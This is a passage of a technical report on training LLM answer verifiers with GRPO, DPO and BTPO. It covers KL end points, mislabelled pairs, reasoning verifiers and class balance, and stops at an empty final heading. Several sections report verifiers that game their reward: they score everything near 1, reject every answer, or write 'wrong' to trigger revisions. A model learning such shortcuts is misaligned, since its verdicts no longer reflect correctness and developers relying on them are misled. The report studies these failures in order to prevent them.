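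Subtracting 4 from both log-odds would bring them to 1 and −1 and raise accuracy to 73%, but such a shift doesn't change the answer-pair loss, as the previous section noted. It does change the GRPO update. At log-odds of 5 and 3, GRPO's weights are 0.08 and 0.21, so a parameter that moves both log-odds together gets a net push of −0.13. By this report's own calculation, if the margin stays at 2 and both answers get the same number of verdicts, the push is zero at log-odds of 1 and −1 and moves them back toward those values from either side.

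The separate verdict-pair losses from the previous section do the same. With β = 1 and reference log-odds of 0, the loss for the $42 solution has a weight of 0.95 and the loss for the $34 solution has 0.01. The choice between answer pairs and verdict pairs therefore matters more here than the choice between RL and DPO.

A developer could instead keep the ranking verifier and move the threshold, accepting an answer only if its log-odds exceed 4. This works for the cable question. On another question, the same verifier might give the correct answer log-odds of 1 and the wrong one −1, so a threshold of 4 would reject both. No single threshold suits both questions, because the loss compared answers only within a question and so did not put log-odds from different questions on a common scale.

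Pure ranking still has an advantage when one kind of answer dominates the data. Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (ADPO), trained models to answer questions about images and then score their own answers between 0 and 1. They tried two rewards for the score:

- **A binary reward** paid 1 if the score and the answer's true quality fell on the same side of their thresholds.
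- **A ranking reward** compared the answer with the other answers to the same question. For a correct answer, it paid the share of incorrect answers that scored lower, and for an incorrect answer, the share of correct answers that scored higher.

Suppose a correct answer scores 0.9 and the two incorrect answers in its group score 0.95 and 0.8. The binary reward with a threshold of 0.5 is 1, and the ranking reward is 0.5.

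Under the binary reward, nearly all scores converged to 1 within 17 training steps, whether or not the answers were correct. More than 80% of the rewarded answers were correct, so a high score usually earned the reward. Training then stalled. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to equal scores earning equal rewards, which leaves no gradient. By their formula, however, equal scores earn equal rewards only if the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect, because an incorrect answer with a score of 1 earns nothing. In mixed groups, the gradient more likely faded because the model had become almost certain to write 1, and the log-probability of a near-certain output has a gradient close to zero.

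The paper measures ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The ranking reward improved AUC by 1.3% on mathematics, 3.6% on locating objects in images and 11.8% on operating phone apps, though the paper elsewhere mentions gains of up to 0.19. Accuracy in choosing the best of eight mathematics answers rose by 1.6%.

Despite its name, ADPO optimises with GRPO, so this experiment compares two rewards rather than GRPO with DPO. It also doesn't show that binary rewards fail on balanced data, because Qiu and colleagues did not control the mix of correct and incorrect answers. They state that the resulting scores are relative, not calibrated probabilities, so they report only ranking measures.

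The ranking skill carried over unevenly to answers from another model. On the MathVista benchmark, the trained model picked the best of eight of its own answers with 65.0% accuracy, while the untrained base model scored 62.3% on the same task. When choosing among answers from a separate GRPO-trained model, the trained model scored 60.5% and the base model 60.7%.

### Where training would end

Many RL runs include a penalty for leaving the reference model: β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. This penalty gives training a definite end point. For a correct answer, the formula in the DPO derivation multiplies the odds of "correct" by exp(1/β), because that verdict earns 1 more than "wrong". In log-odds,

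**z = z_ref + 1/β**

For an answer that should be rejected, the 1/β term changes sign. A verifier that starts at p = 0.5 on a correct answer ends at 0.73 with β = 1 and at 0.99995 with β = 0.1. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the relation between reward and policy for a tabular model, which can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. A neural network shares parameters between prompts, so it may not reach the probabilities this relation gives for every prompt.

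DPO has no such end point if its labels are perfect. For a correct answer, the verdict-pair loss derived earlier, −log logistic(β(z − z_ref)), keeps falling as z rises and reaches zero only at infinity. Because labels from an answer key are deterministic, this is an instance of a general weakness that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identify in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*: DPO overfits and the KL penalty loses its effect when preferences are deterministic or nearly so.

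The mismatch comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO assumes. Under that model, a reward difference of 1 should produce the right preference only 73% of the time, because logistic(1) = 0.73. Labels that are always right imply an infinite reward difference. The following original derivation makes the relation exact. Suppose a fraction a of the preferences are right, and write m for β(z − z_ref). The average loss is

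−a · log logistic(m) − (1 − a) · log logistic(−m)

Setting its derivative to zero gives logistic(m) = a, and so

**z = z_ref + log(a/(1 − a)) / β**

DPO and RL reach the same end point when log(a/(1 − a)) = 1, or a = 0.73, where a is the fraction of labels that are right. DPO moves the log-odds 2.9 times as far as RL with clean rewards when 95% of the labels are right, and 0.4 times as far when 60% are right.

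The two methods agree at 73% when DPO trains on noisy preferences and RL on clean rewards. If both receive the same noisy labels, RL's expected reward difference shrinks to 2a − 1, and its log-odds move by (2a − 1)/β. DPO then moves the log-odds at least twice as far as RL for every a above 0.5. At a = 0.73, DPO moves them by 1/β and RL by 0.46/β.

For the log-odds loss on an answer pair, the preferred labelling has two right verdicts and the dispreferred one has none, so their rewards differ by 2. For the loss to match RL, the preferences would have to be right with probability logistic(2) = 0.88. Even then, the loss determines only the difference between the two answers' log-odds, while RL with a KL penalty determines the log-odds of each answer.

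Real training usually stops before any of these points. In the one-parameter calculation above, though, DPO doesn't slow down much before it reaches the RL end point, where its weight is still 54% of its starting value.

GRPO with a KL penalty has yet another end point, because it divides the reward by the spread. The advantages of a success and a failure differ by 1/s instead of 1. Mroueh analyses what happens if each round of training finds the best model for the advantages computed from the previous one. Leaving out a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero, the log-odds of success after round n are

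**z_n = z_ref + 1/(β · s_(n−1))**

where s_(n−1) is the reward spread in the previous round. If the process settles, it settles at a fixed point, a value of p that the formula maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than the reference model's success probability. Since s is never more than 0.5, the log-odds move by at least 2/β, twice as far as with the raw reward.

There can be several fixed points, and p = 1 is almost always one of them. With β = 5 and a reference probability of 0.5, the equation also has a stable fixed point at 0.60 and an unstable one at 0.9992. A verifier that starts at p = 0.5 settles at 0.60, while one that started above 0.9992 would continue towards 1. The table gives end points for a correct answer with a reference probability of 0.5.

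| β | RL on the raw 0/1 reward | GRPO, fixed point reached from 0.5 | DPO, perfect labels | DPO, 73% of labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 | Almost 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | Almost 1 | 1 | 0.99995 |

An original calculation shows that, for a reference probability of 0.5, the jump in the GRPO column occurs at a β of about 1.51, because the lower fixed point exists only above that value. Mroueh's experiment used β = 0.1, and Qiu and colleagues used 0.01. At such values, the penalty in this analysis would not keep GRPO from reaching near-certainty, and GRPO's end point is practically the same as DPO's on perfect labels.

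The process doesn't always settle. Mroueh gives an example with β = 5 and a reference model that succeeds only 0.1% of the time. The spread in rewards is tiny at first, so the formula raises the success rate to about 35% in the first round. The spread is then large, so the rate falls to 0.15% in the second round, before rising to 14% in the third. Some problems in Mroueh's experiment showed similar swings.

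That experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to solve grade-school mathematics problems, not to verify answers. Its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. This is far below the fixed-point formula's prediction with β = 0.1, under which the success rate would be close to 100% on every problem the model could solve at all. Mroueh found that success rates moved towards the predicted values and then levelled off, and attributed the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors. The theory also omits clipping and uses the exact KL divergence, whereas GRPO code estimates it.

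*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example in which DPO also lowers the probability of the preferred output, along with that of the rejected one. The model in that example can't adjust every output's probability freely, so DPO wrongly assigns high rewards to outputs that never appeared in the data, and the lost probability moves to them. This can't happen when a verifier outputs only a verdict, because the probabilities of "correct" and "wrong" add up to one.

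### What a wrong label does

A wrong label reverses a DPO pair, so that the worse output becomes the preferred one. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, works out the effect. At the start of training, a reversed pair has exactly the opposite update to the correct pair. Later it has a stronger one. If the model has learned to favour the right output by a margin Δ, measured as the change in log-odds from the reference, the correct pair has weight β · logistic(−βΔ) and the reversed pair has weight β · logistic(βΔ). Their ratio is

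**exp(βΔ)**

DPO treats a pair with reversed labels as a serious mistake by the model and makes a correspondingly large correction. If a verifier has gone from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 on a correct answer, its log-odds have risen by Δ = 4.6. One reversed pair then has as much weight in the gradient as 99 correctly labelled pairs if β = 1, but only as much as 1.6 if β = 0.1.

A short derivation, original to this report, shows that GRPO gives a wrong label the same weight as a right one. Mislabelling an answer swaps rewards of 0 and 1 throughout the group. The group mean changes from M to 1 − M and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. The update therefore becomes −s · ∇z instead of s · ∇z, at any stage of training and for any group size. Clipping can disturb this symmetry if its limits differ for successes and failures, as they do in CoVerRL.

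The table shows the average effect if 10% of labels are wrong and the verifier can't distinguish them from the correct ones. The DPO weights omit the factor β.

| βΔ | DPO weight, correct pair | DPO weight, reversed pair | DPO net push | GRPO net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 · s |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.8 · s |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.8 · s |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.08 | 0.8 · s |

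The growing weight of the reversed pairs helps by stopping DPO at βΔ = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, the end point from the earlier formula, whereas GRPO without a KL penalty continues towards certainty. But if the verifier can recognise the mislabelled answers, it can learn each of them separately. On a mislabelled correct answer that the verifier accepts 99% of the time, GRPO starts to teach the wrong verdict with a weight of only 0.10, compared with 0.50 at p = 0.5, while DPO with β = 1 starts with nearly its maximum weight.

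Lin's experiments show how often reversals occur, though the trained models answer questions rather than verify answers. Two Gemini models scored four answers to each question in the MMMU benchmark, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a DPO pair. For one combination of learner and verifier, 12.0% of the pairs put an incorrect answer above a correct one. Keeping only pairs whose preferred answer had a verifier confidence of at least 0.9 reduced this to 4.6%. For another combination, the same filter reduced it only from 15.1% to 12.9%.

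Across six such pairings, training on all pairs lowered accuracy on unseen questions by 1.4 points on average, and training on the filtered pairs raised it by 1.0 point. In the first pairing, accuracy averaged over three runs was 51.4% before training, 50.5% after training on all pairs, and 54.0% after training on the filtered pairs. A version of DPO that corrects for an assumed rate of reversals reached 52.0%.

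Reversals can't account for all of the damage. In the first pairing, the preferred answer was correct in 41% of the unfiltered pairs and 12% of pairs were reversals, so many pairs must have contained two incorrect answers. The filter raised the share of pairs with a correct preferred answer to 64%. The experiments fixed β at 0.1, so they don't test whether reversed pairs gain influence as the formula predicts.

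Errors can instead affect each sampled verdict separately, so that the same verdict on the same answer sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. Rad and colleagues find that the effect of training under this kind of noise depends on J, the rate at which good outputs earn a reward minus the rate at which bad outputs do. Training improves the model if J is positive, stalls if J is zero and makes it worse if J is negative. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python programs, accuracy on held-out problems switched between rising and falling at about J = 0. In their theory, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result as long as J stays positive.

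This noise slows GRPO most when the verifier is good. Suppose 10% of rewards flip at random, so J = 0.8. At p = 0.5 the GRPO weight falls by 20%, from 0.50 to 0.40. At p = 0.99 it falls by 74%, from 0.099 to 0.026, because the random flips keep the reward spread large when the verdict hardly varies. Wrong labels that stay fixed for each answer would reduce the average weight by only 20% at either value of p.

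*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Symmetric flips shrink the expected reward difference and shift the average reward, and the paper argues that GRPO's normalisation cancels both effects exactly, leaving only extra variance. But the cancellation isn't exact, because GRPO divides by the spread of the noisy rewards, not of their expected values. A run with 10% of rewards flipped did lose less than the 20% that the shrinkage alone might suggest, but the paper's other explanation is more convincing. The Adam optimiser scales its steps by the size of recent gradients, which removes any shrinkage that all prompts share. It can't remove the difference between a 20% loss on uncertain answers and a 74% loss on nearly settled ones.

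## Verifiers that reason before they judge

The derivations so far assume the verifier outputs only a verdict, but most generative verifiers write reasoning first, often hundreds of tokens. The GRPO formula still holds on average, as long as p accounts for all the reasoning the verifier might write. Individual updates become noisier, because each adjusts the reasoning as well as the verdict. DPO changes more, because after the first step its weight depends on the wording and length of the sampled text.

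### The probability of a verdict over all reasoning

Let c be a reasoning text, π(c) the probability that the verifier writes it about a given answer, and p(c) the probability that the verdict "correct" follows it. The overall probability of "correct" is

**p = Σ π(c) · p(c)**

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text. This is the marginal probability of the verdict. Nobody can compute the full sum, but sampling gives an estimate. Zhang and colleagues had their verifier write 32 separate checks of each solution and averaged the probability of "Yes" after each one.

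GRPO's advantage depends only on the verdict, so the expected update needs just two averages: the mean log-probability gradient over outputs that end in "correct", and the same over outputs that end in "wrong". An output's probability times the gradient of its log-probability is the gradient of the probability itself. Adding these up over all outputs that end in "correct" gives ∇p, and dividing by their total probability gives the average:

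∇p / p = ∇ log p

For outputs that end in "wrong", the average is ∇ log(1 − p). This average and the one for the opposite verdict are the two gradients in the single-answer derivation, so the rest of that derivation applies unchanged. The expected update is s · ∇z for a correct answer and −s · ∇z for an answer that should be rejected, with s and z now calculated from the marginal p. The same condition for an even contrast between two answers also applies.

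*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* proves a more general result for any set of outputs that earn the reward. If p is the total probability of the set, the expected gradient is ∇p multiplied by a number that depends only on p and the group size. For a verifier, the set contains every text that ends in the target verdict. Small groups therefore change the length of the expected update but not its direction.

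The two verdicts are symmetric only if every output reaches one. CoVerRL limits responses to 2,048 tokens, so a long check can reach the limit before giving a verdict. Suppose a verifier writes "correct" 60% of the time, "wrong" 30% of the time and no verdict 10% of the time. Its success rate is 0.6 if the answer is correct but 0.3 if the answer should be rejected, instead of the 0.4 that symmetry would give. Lowering the probability of one verdict then no longer raises the probability of the other by the same amount.

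### What a single sample teaches

In an invented example, the verifier judges the correct $34 solution to the cable question and can write only two reasoning texts. A careful text, with probability 0.6, recomputes every price, and "correct" follows it 90% of the time. A careless text, with probability 0.4, overlooks the discount, and "correct" follows it 40% of the time. The marginal probability is

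p = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7

and the spread s is 0.46. The four possible outputs have these advantages:

| Reasoning | Verdict | Share of samples | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | "correct" | 54% | 0.65 |
| Careful | "wrong" | 6% | −1.53 |
| Careless | "correct" | 16% | 0.65 |
| Careless | "wrong" | 24% | −1.53 |

On average, the careful text has an advantage of 0.44 and the careless text −0.65, so training shifts probability towards careful reasoning, as the formula predicts. But 22% of the samples shift it the other way. A careful check with a slip at the end gets the full penalty on every token, including the correct arithmetic, and a careless check that ends in the right verdict gets the full reward. In a group of eight samples, there is a 39% chance of at least one careful check with the wrong verdict.

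Such a sample does the most damage when the verifier is usually right. If it is the only failure in a group of eight, its advantage is −2.65, as large as the combined advantage of the seven successes but opposite in sign, and that one text determines the whole negative part of the update. This would not matter with bare verdicts, because all failures would have the same gradient.

Longer outputs also have noisier gradients. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, estimate that the variance of an output's gradient is proportional to its number of tokens, assuming that the tokens contribute equal and uncorrelated noise. They found the same pattern in 128 answers that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to a mathematics question. If this holds for verifiers, a 500-token judgement has 100 times the gradient variance of a five-token one, so it would take 100 times as many samples to average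 the noise down to the same level.

The original GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, which reduces this noise but changes what training optimises. Suppose the careful text has 400 tokens and the careless one 100. Each token of the careless text then gets four times the weight, and the average update is no longer exactly s · ∇z. He and colleagues propose VL Norm, a normalisation that still gives shorter outputs more weight but fixes the total weight in a group. With VL Norm, a GRPO variant needed 375 steps on CountDown, a number puzzle, to reach the accuracy that had previously taken 1,000. They describe VL Norm as unbiased, but their proof assumes that an output's length is unrelated to its expected gradient. That assumption fails in this example because the longer text is also the better one.

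Selecting reasoning by its verdict causes similar problems outside reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues considered training only on checks that ended in the right verdict, but found that these were often still poor, since a guess is right half the time. For example, if 30% of checks identify the mistake and the other 70% are guesses, 54% of the checks that pass the filter are guesses. Before filtering, they therefore gave a reference solution to the model that wrote the checks, which made mistakes easier to find. They did not give the reference solution to the verifier itself.

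A verifier can also reduce the noise by using the probability of the right verdict as the reward, instead of sampling a verdict. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduces this approach, called VeriFree, for models that answer questions. The model writes its reasoning, the training program inserts the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model gives to that answer. The gradient then has two parts:

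∇p = average over c of [ p(c) · ∇ log π(c) + ∇p(c) ]

The first part makes reasoning more likely if it leads to the right answer, and the second makes the right answer more likely given that reasoning. Replacing a random outcome with its known average in this way, called Rao–Blackwellisation, lowers the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its expected value.

In the two-text example, the careful text would get a reward of 0.9 every time and the careless text 0.4. Subtracting the mean of 0.7 and dividing by the same s gives advantages of 0.44 and −0.65, so no sample of the careful text gets a penalty. The variance of the update to the choice between the two texts falls by a factor of 19 (original calculation). The improvement would be smaller if the reasoning nearly always settled the verdict, because p(c) would already be close to 0 or 1.

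### Why DPO depends on the wording

DPO is a trajectory-level contrast because it compares whole outputs, which for a verifier consist of a reasoning text followed by a verdict. A verdict-level contrast would instead compare the total probabilities of "correct" and "wrong", using the marginal log-odds z.

GRPO combines the two levels. As the pairwise form in *When Right Meets Wrong* shows, its gradient contrasts whole texts, but its weights depend only on how many verdicts were right. DPO's weight depends on the texts themselves. If the preferred output has reasoning c_w and verdict v_w, and the dispreferred output has c_l and v_l, the margin inside the logistic function is

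β · [ (change in log π(c_w) − change in log π(c_l)) + (change in log π(v_w after c_w) − change in log π(v_l after c_l)) ]

where each change is measured from the reference model. At the start of training every change is zero, so the earlier match with GRPO still holds on average, now with the marginal z. Later, the reasoning can dominate the margin.

Suppose the preferred and dispreferred reasoning texts each have 500 tokens, and training has raised the log-probability of each token in the first by 0.01 and lowered that of each token in the second by 0.01. Each token's probability changes by about 1%, but together the changes add 10 to the bracket. With β = 0.1 the margin is 1, and the pair's logistic weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, even if the verdict is no more reliable than before. If each text had 50 tokens, the weight would be 0.48.

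Raising the probability of the right verdict after each text from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 4.6 to the bracket, less than half as much as the small changes in wording. DPO can therefore treat a pair as learned because the model has become more likely to repeat one text and less likely to repeat the other, even if it judges the answer no better.

A difference in length between the two texts can also change the weight. If the preferred text has 500 tokens, the dispreferred one has 200, and the log-probability of every token in both falls by 0.01, the bracket changes by −3. The weight then rises to 0.57, as if the model had got worse at ranking this pair.

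A fixed reference model lets these changes in wording build up. In its DPO-like loss for two-sample GRPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses the model that generated the samples as the reference, so each new round of sampling resets the changes to zero.

A developer could also apply the DPO loss to the marginal log-odds, which would make the weight depend on the verdict alone. This requires estimating z from several reasoning texts, because an estimate from a single text is biased. In the two-text example, the true log-odds are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The log-odds after a single text are 2.20 or −0.41, with an expected value of 1.16. The bias arises because averaging logarithms does not give the logarithm of the average, and it shrinks as the number of texts grows.

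### Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization

*Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method later renamed Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO). It trains a model to predict which of two responses a person prefers. The data do not contain the reasoning behind the prediction, so the method treats it as a latent variable and averages over it in the likelihood, using marginal probabilities for answer pairs.

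The model judges each response separately. It first writes a critique, and a follow-up question then asks whether the response is good. Training doesn't sample an answer to that question. It reads off the probability of "Yes", so the model can't lose its score by formatting the verdict badly. Write p+ for the marginal probability of "Yes" for the preferred response and p- for the other one. The probability of the observed preference is

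p+ / (p+ + p-)

and the loss is minus its logarithm. Differentiating the loss gives the update

**−∇L = ( p- / (p+ + p-) ) · (∇ log p+ − ∇ log p-)**

Feng and colleagues call the first factor the misalignment weight. It is the probability the model gives to the wrong preference, so it shrinks as the model learns the pair. One printed formula for estimating it has p+ in the numerator instead of p-, which contradicts their gradient and would give more weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

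The second factor requires the gradient of log p, which includes the sum over all reasoning. BTPO estimates it by sampling n critiques of each response. Each critique gets a weight equal to its share of the total "Yes" probability:

ω_i = p(c_i) / Σ p(c_j)

∇ log p ≈ Σ ω_i · [ ∇ log p(c_i) + ∇ log π(c_i) ]

The first term in the bracket, the judgement term, changes the probability of "Yes" after a given critique. The second, the reasoning term, changes the probability of writing that critique. The update raises both probabilities for the preferred response and lowers both for the rejected one.

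In an invented example with n = 2, the critiques of the preferred response have "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and those of the other response have 0.1 and 0.5. The estimates are p+ = 0.65 and p- = 0.30, so the misalignment weight is 0.30/0.95 = 0.32.

| Critique | Probability of "Yes" | ω | ω minus 1/n | Effect on the critique's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, first | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.19 | Raises it |
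| Preferred response, second | 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.19 | Lowers it |
| Other response, first | 0.1 | 0.17 | −0.33 | Raises it |
| Other response, second | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | Lowers it |

Subtracting 1/n, the average weight, works like subtracting the group mean in GRPO. Without it, the reasoning term would make every critique of the preferred response more likely, including any that led to a low score. The signs reverse for the rejected response, where a good critique leads to "No".

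The two terms interact, because changing the judgement also changes the weights used to reward the reasoning. BTPO therefore alternates between them, updating the judgement term first, recalculating both kinds of weight, and then updating the reasoning with clipping as in GRPO. It uses no reference model. The reasoning update also divides by the length of each critique, so the algorithm departs somewhat from the exact gradient. The estimates become exact only as the number of critiques grows, and Feng and colleagues used four per response.

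BTPO optimises the log-probability of a positive verdict on one answer minus that of the same verdict on another, which is the kind of contrast that Pan and colleagues attribute to balanced GRPO. BTPO's gradient has exactly this form because the loss itself compares log-probabilities. The missing Z term is not a problem either, because the loss scores responses directly instead of deriving their rewards from a reference model.

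However, the bias towards rejection described earlier remains. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.08 and 0.01 give the same loss as 0.8 and 0.1. A model with the lower pair would rank the responses correctly but answer "No" to both almost every time. BTPO is therefore suited to ranking responses, but not to judging whether each one is correct.

### How well BTPO predicts preferences

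Feng and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on preference data covering helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics. They compared BTPO with two baselines that don't reason: a standard Bradley–Terry scorer, which outputs a number, and GRAM, which reads both responses and names the better one. Two other baselines reason first and are trained with GRPO. The pairwise version reads both responses and is rewarded for naming the preferred one. The pointwise version writes a score for each response separately and is rewarded if the preferred one scores higher. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

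| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scorer | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| GRAM | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| GRPO, pairwise | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

BTPO beat the Bradley–Terry scorer in all twelve combinations of model and data, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. The largest gain was on mathematics with the smaller Qwen model, where accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.4%.

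The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret. Both GRPO versions had to write their verdict or score in a fixed format, while BTPO read a probability directly from the model. Feng and colleagues attribute accuracies below 50% mainly to formatting errors and report them as 50%, so the table doesn't show how often the baselines failed this way. They gave none of the models initial supervised training, which might have taught the format.

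To test this explanation, they evaluated RM-R1, an existing judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had received supervised training and reinforcement learning. It scored only 55.0% on the mathematics pairs, and 55.9% after further training on their data. Formatting is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but BTPO still differs from these baselines in score, prompt and objective at once. None of the baselines was trained with rewards for separate verdicts of "correct" and "wrong" on balanced sets of answers, so the results don't show whether BTPO would outperform CoVerRL's verifier training.

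Two ablations with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct separate BTPO's components more clearly:

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scorer | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Bradley–Terry scorer with critiques from the untrained model | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO without the misalignment weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

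Giving the standard scorer critiques from the untrained model changed its accuracy by less than one point, so adding reasoning alone explains little of BTPO's advantage over it. Training the reasoning seems to matter more, although BTPO also scores responses differently than the standard scorer does.

Removing the misalignment weight lowered the mathematics score by 19.5 points. Without it, the update follows the gradient of log p+ − log p-. This difference has no upper limit because p- can always move closer to zero, and pairs that the model already ranks correctly keep their full influence. Contrasting good and bad answers is therefore not enough to make training work well, and the weights, which differ between GRPO, DPO and BTPO, can matter a great deal.

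### CoVerRL without reasoning

Pan and colleagues tested how much CoVerRL depends on written reasoning by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with extended reasoning during verification (thinking mode) and without it (non-thinking mode). In non-thinking mode, the average response shrank from over 500 tokens to almost none within 100 training steps, until the model wrote little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". Its verification accuracy on MATH500 stayed well below that of the thinking mode throughout training. Pan and colleagues conclude that effective verification requires reasoning.

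The experiment does show that rewarding the right verdict doesn't reliably preserve reasoning. On a correct answer, a reasoning text has an average advantage of (p(c) − p)/s, so training favours it only if it makes the right verdict more likely than usual. Before training, this model judged its own MATH500 solutions with only 55.8% accuracy, which suggests that its reasoning initially added little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the thinking mode started from the same model and kept its reasoning. If the implementation divides by length, as the original GRPO does, that would also favour short outputs, because each token in a five-token success would get 100 times the weight of a token in a 500-token success. Pan and colleagues did not test either cause.

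Their broader conclusion needs more evidence than one small model and one benchmark. The two modes differ in their instructions and throughout training, not only in the length of the final check. The verifier also shares its parameters with the model that writes the solutions, and its verdicts filter the training data, so poor early verification can worsen later labels. A cleaner test would vary the reasoning while holding the answers and labels fixed, which is closer to what Venkatkrishna and colleagues did with code verifiers.

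Bare verdicts can still be useful despite the collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers to imitate a single "Yes" or "No" and found that they outperformed discriminative verifiers, and that adding reasoning improved them further. Those verifiers learned from reliable labels, while CoVerRL's had to learn from majority votes.

Longer responses also don't guarantee an independent check. In one of Pan and colleagues' sample outputs, about three logarithmic equations, the verifier makes the same substitutions as the solution in the same order. This solution is correct, but in the angle problem described earlier, the verifier repeated the mistake by retracing the solution's steps.

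## Balanced training and the verifier that rejects everything

If most answers in the training data are wrong, a verifier can earn a high reward without checking any of them. With three wrong answers for every correct one, a verifier that always answers "wrong" is right 75% of the time. Pan and colleagues use equal numbers of verdicts on both sides partly to prevent this, and they report that one baseline verifier ended up rejecting almost everything. Other experiments support balancing more directly, and a simple model shows how the numbers of positive and negative examples can produce this collapse.

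### The collapse in the CoVerRL experiments

The baseline combines two existing methods. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on its own majority answers, without an answer key. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to solve a problem, judge its own solution, and revise it only if the verdict is "wrong". Pan and colleagues ran PAG with majority answers in place of true labels on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The verifier came to recognise almost none of the correct answers and reject nearly all of the wrong ones.

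Accuracy after revision fell from about 0.45 to almost zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too. Rejecting every solution would not by itself cause the first drop, because the model revises each rejected solution and should get some right. The revisions must therefore have become nearly always wrong.

Pan and colleagues argue that without balanced sampling, the model overfits to the features of wrong solutions, because these differ widely while solutions that reach the majority answer tend to share similar reasoning. This could explain why the verifier rejects unfamiliar correct solutions. It explains less well why the verifier also rejects familiar ones, since similar examples reinforce each other in training. Pan and colleagues don't report how many positive and negative examples the baseline had. TTRL makes a model's answers more uniform over time, which should increase the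 share of positives.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balanced training, because the baseline used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and CoVerRL uses GRPO. Pan and colleagues credit both balancing and GRPO for their method's stability. CoVerRL's question filter is a separate safeguard. If the verifier accepted majority solutions only 10% of the time, fewer than one question in 2,000 would pass the filter, and training on verdicts would nearly stop before the verifier came to reject everything.

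The filter doesn't seem essential, though. When Pan and colleagues removed it from CoVerRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MATH500 accuracy after revision was 70.3%, compared with 71.9% for the full method. That leaves balance and the choice of algorithm as the main candidate explanations, although this test used a different model from the one that collapsed.

PPO without balancing doesn't always cause a collapse either. Jiang and colleagues used PPO with true labels and don't describe balancing the verifier's data. Their trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct recognised 91.2% of its correct MATH500 answers and rejected 65.8% of its wrong ones. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 94.2% and 76.4%. These models solved about 62% and 80% of the problems on the first attempt, so most of their answers were correct, at least on this benchmark. A verifier trained on such a mix has no incentive to reject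 everything.

Jiang and colleagues produced the same collapse in another way. In PAG, each verdict normally earns credit only for its own accuracy. When they also credited the verdict with rewards from the later revision, the model always wrote "The answer is wrong". An inaccurate verdict could then earn a reward if it triggered a revision that succeeded. Pan and colleagues kept PAG's separation of rewards in their baseline, so this shouldn't be the cause of the collapse there. But Jiang and colleagues' result shows that a verifier can learn to reject everything for reasons other than unbalanced data.

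### Collapse with true labels

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) test balance most directly in *Critique to Verify*. They taught a verifier to write critiques by supervised training, then used reinforcement learning on labelled solutions to mathematics problems. When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the model quickly shifted towards judging every solution "False". Sampling correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem. The labels came from an answer key, so errors in majority voting can't explain the collapse.

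*RL Tango* (2025) reports the same failure with GRPO. Its verifier judges solutions from a second model that is learning to solve the problems and gets most of them wrong at first. With the standard advantages, the verifier soon predicted "incorrect" every time, which the paper calls a "trivial but locally stable solution". The fix keeps the unbalanced data but multiplies each advantage by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in its class (correct or incorrect), so verdicts on the rarer correct solutions count for more.

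The same problem occurs when training classifiers. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses GRPO to train models to classify documents. Without balancing, the model over-predicted the most common class and collapsed on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. The paper also notes that equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal influence, because groups whose outputs are all right or all wrong contribute no gradient. Its method therefore fills each class's quota with groups that contain both right and wrong outputs where possible.

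### A toy model of balance

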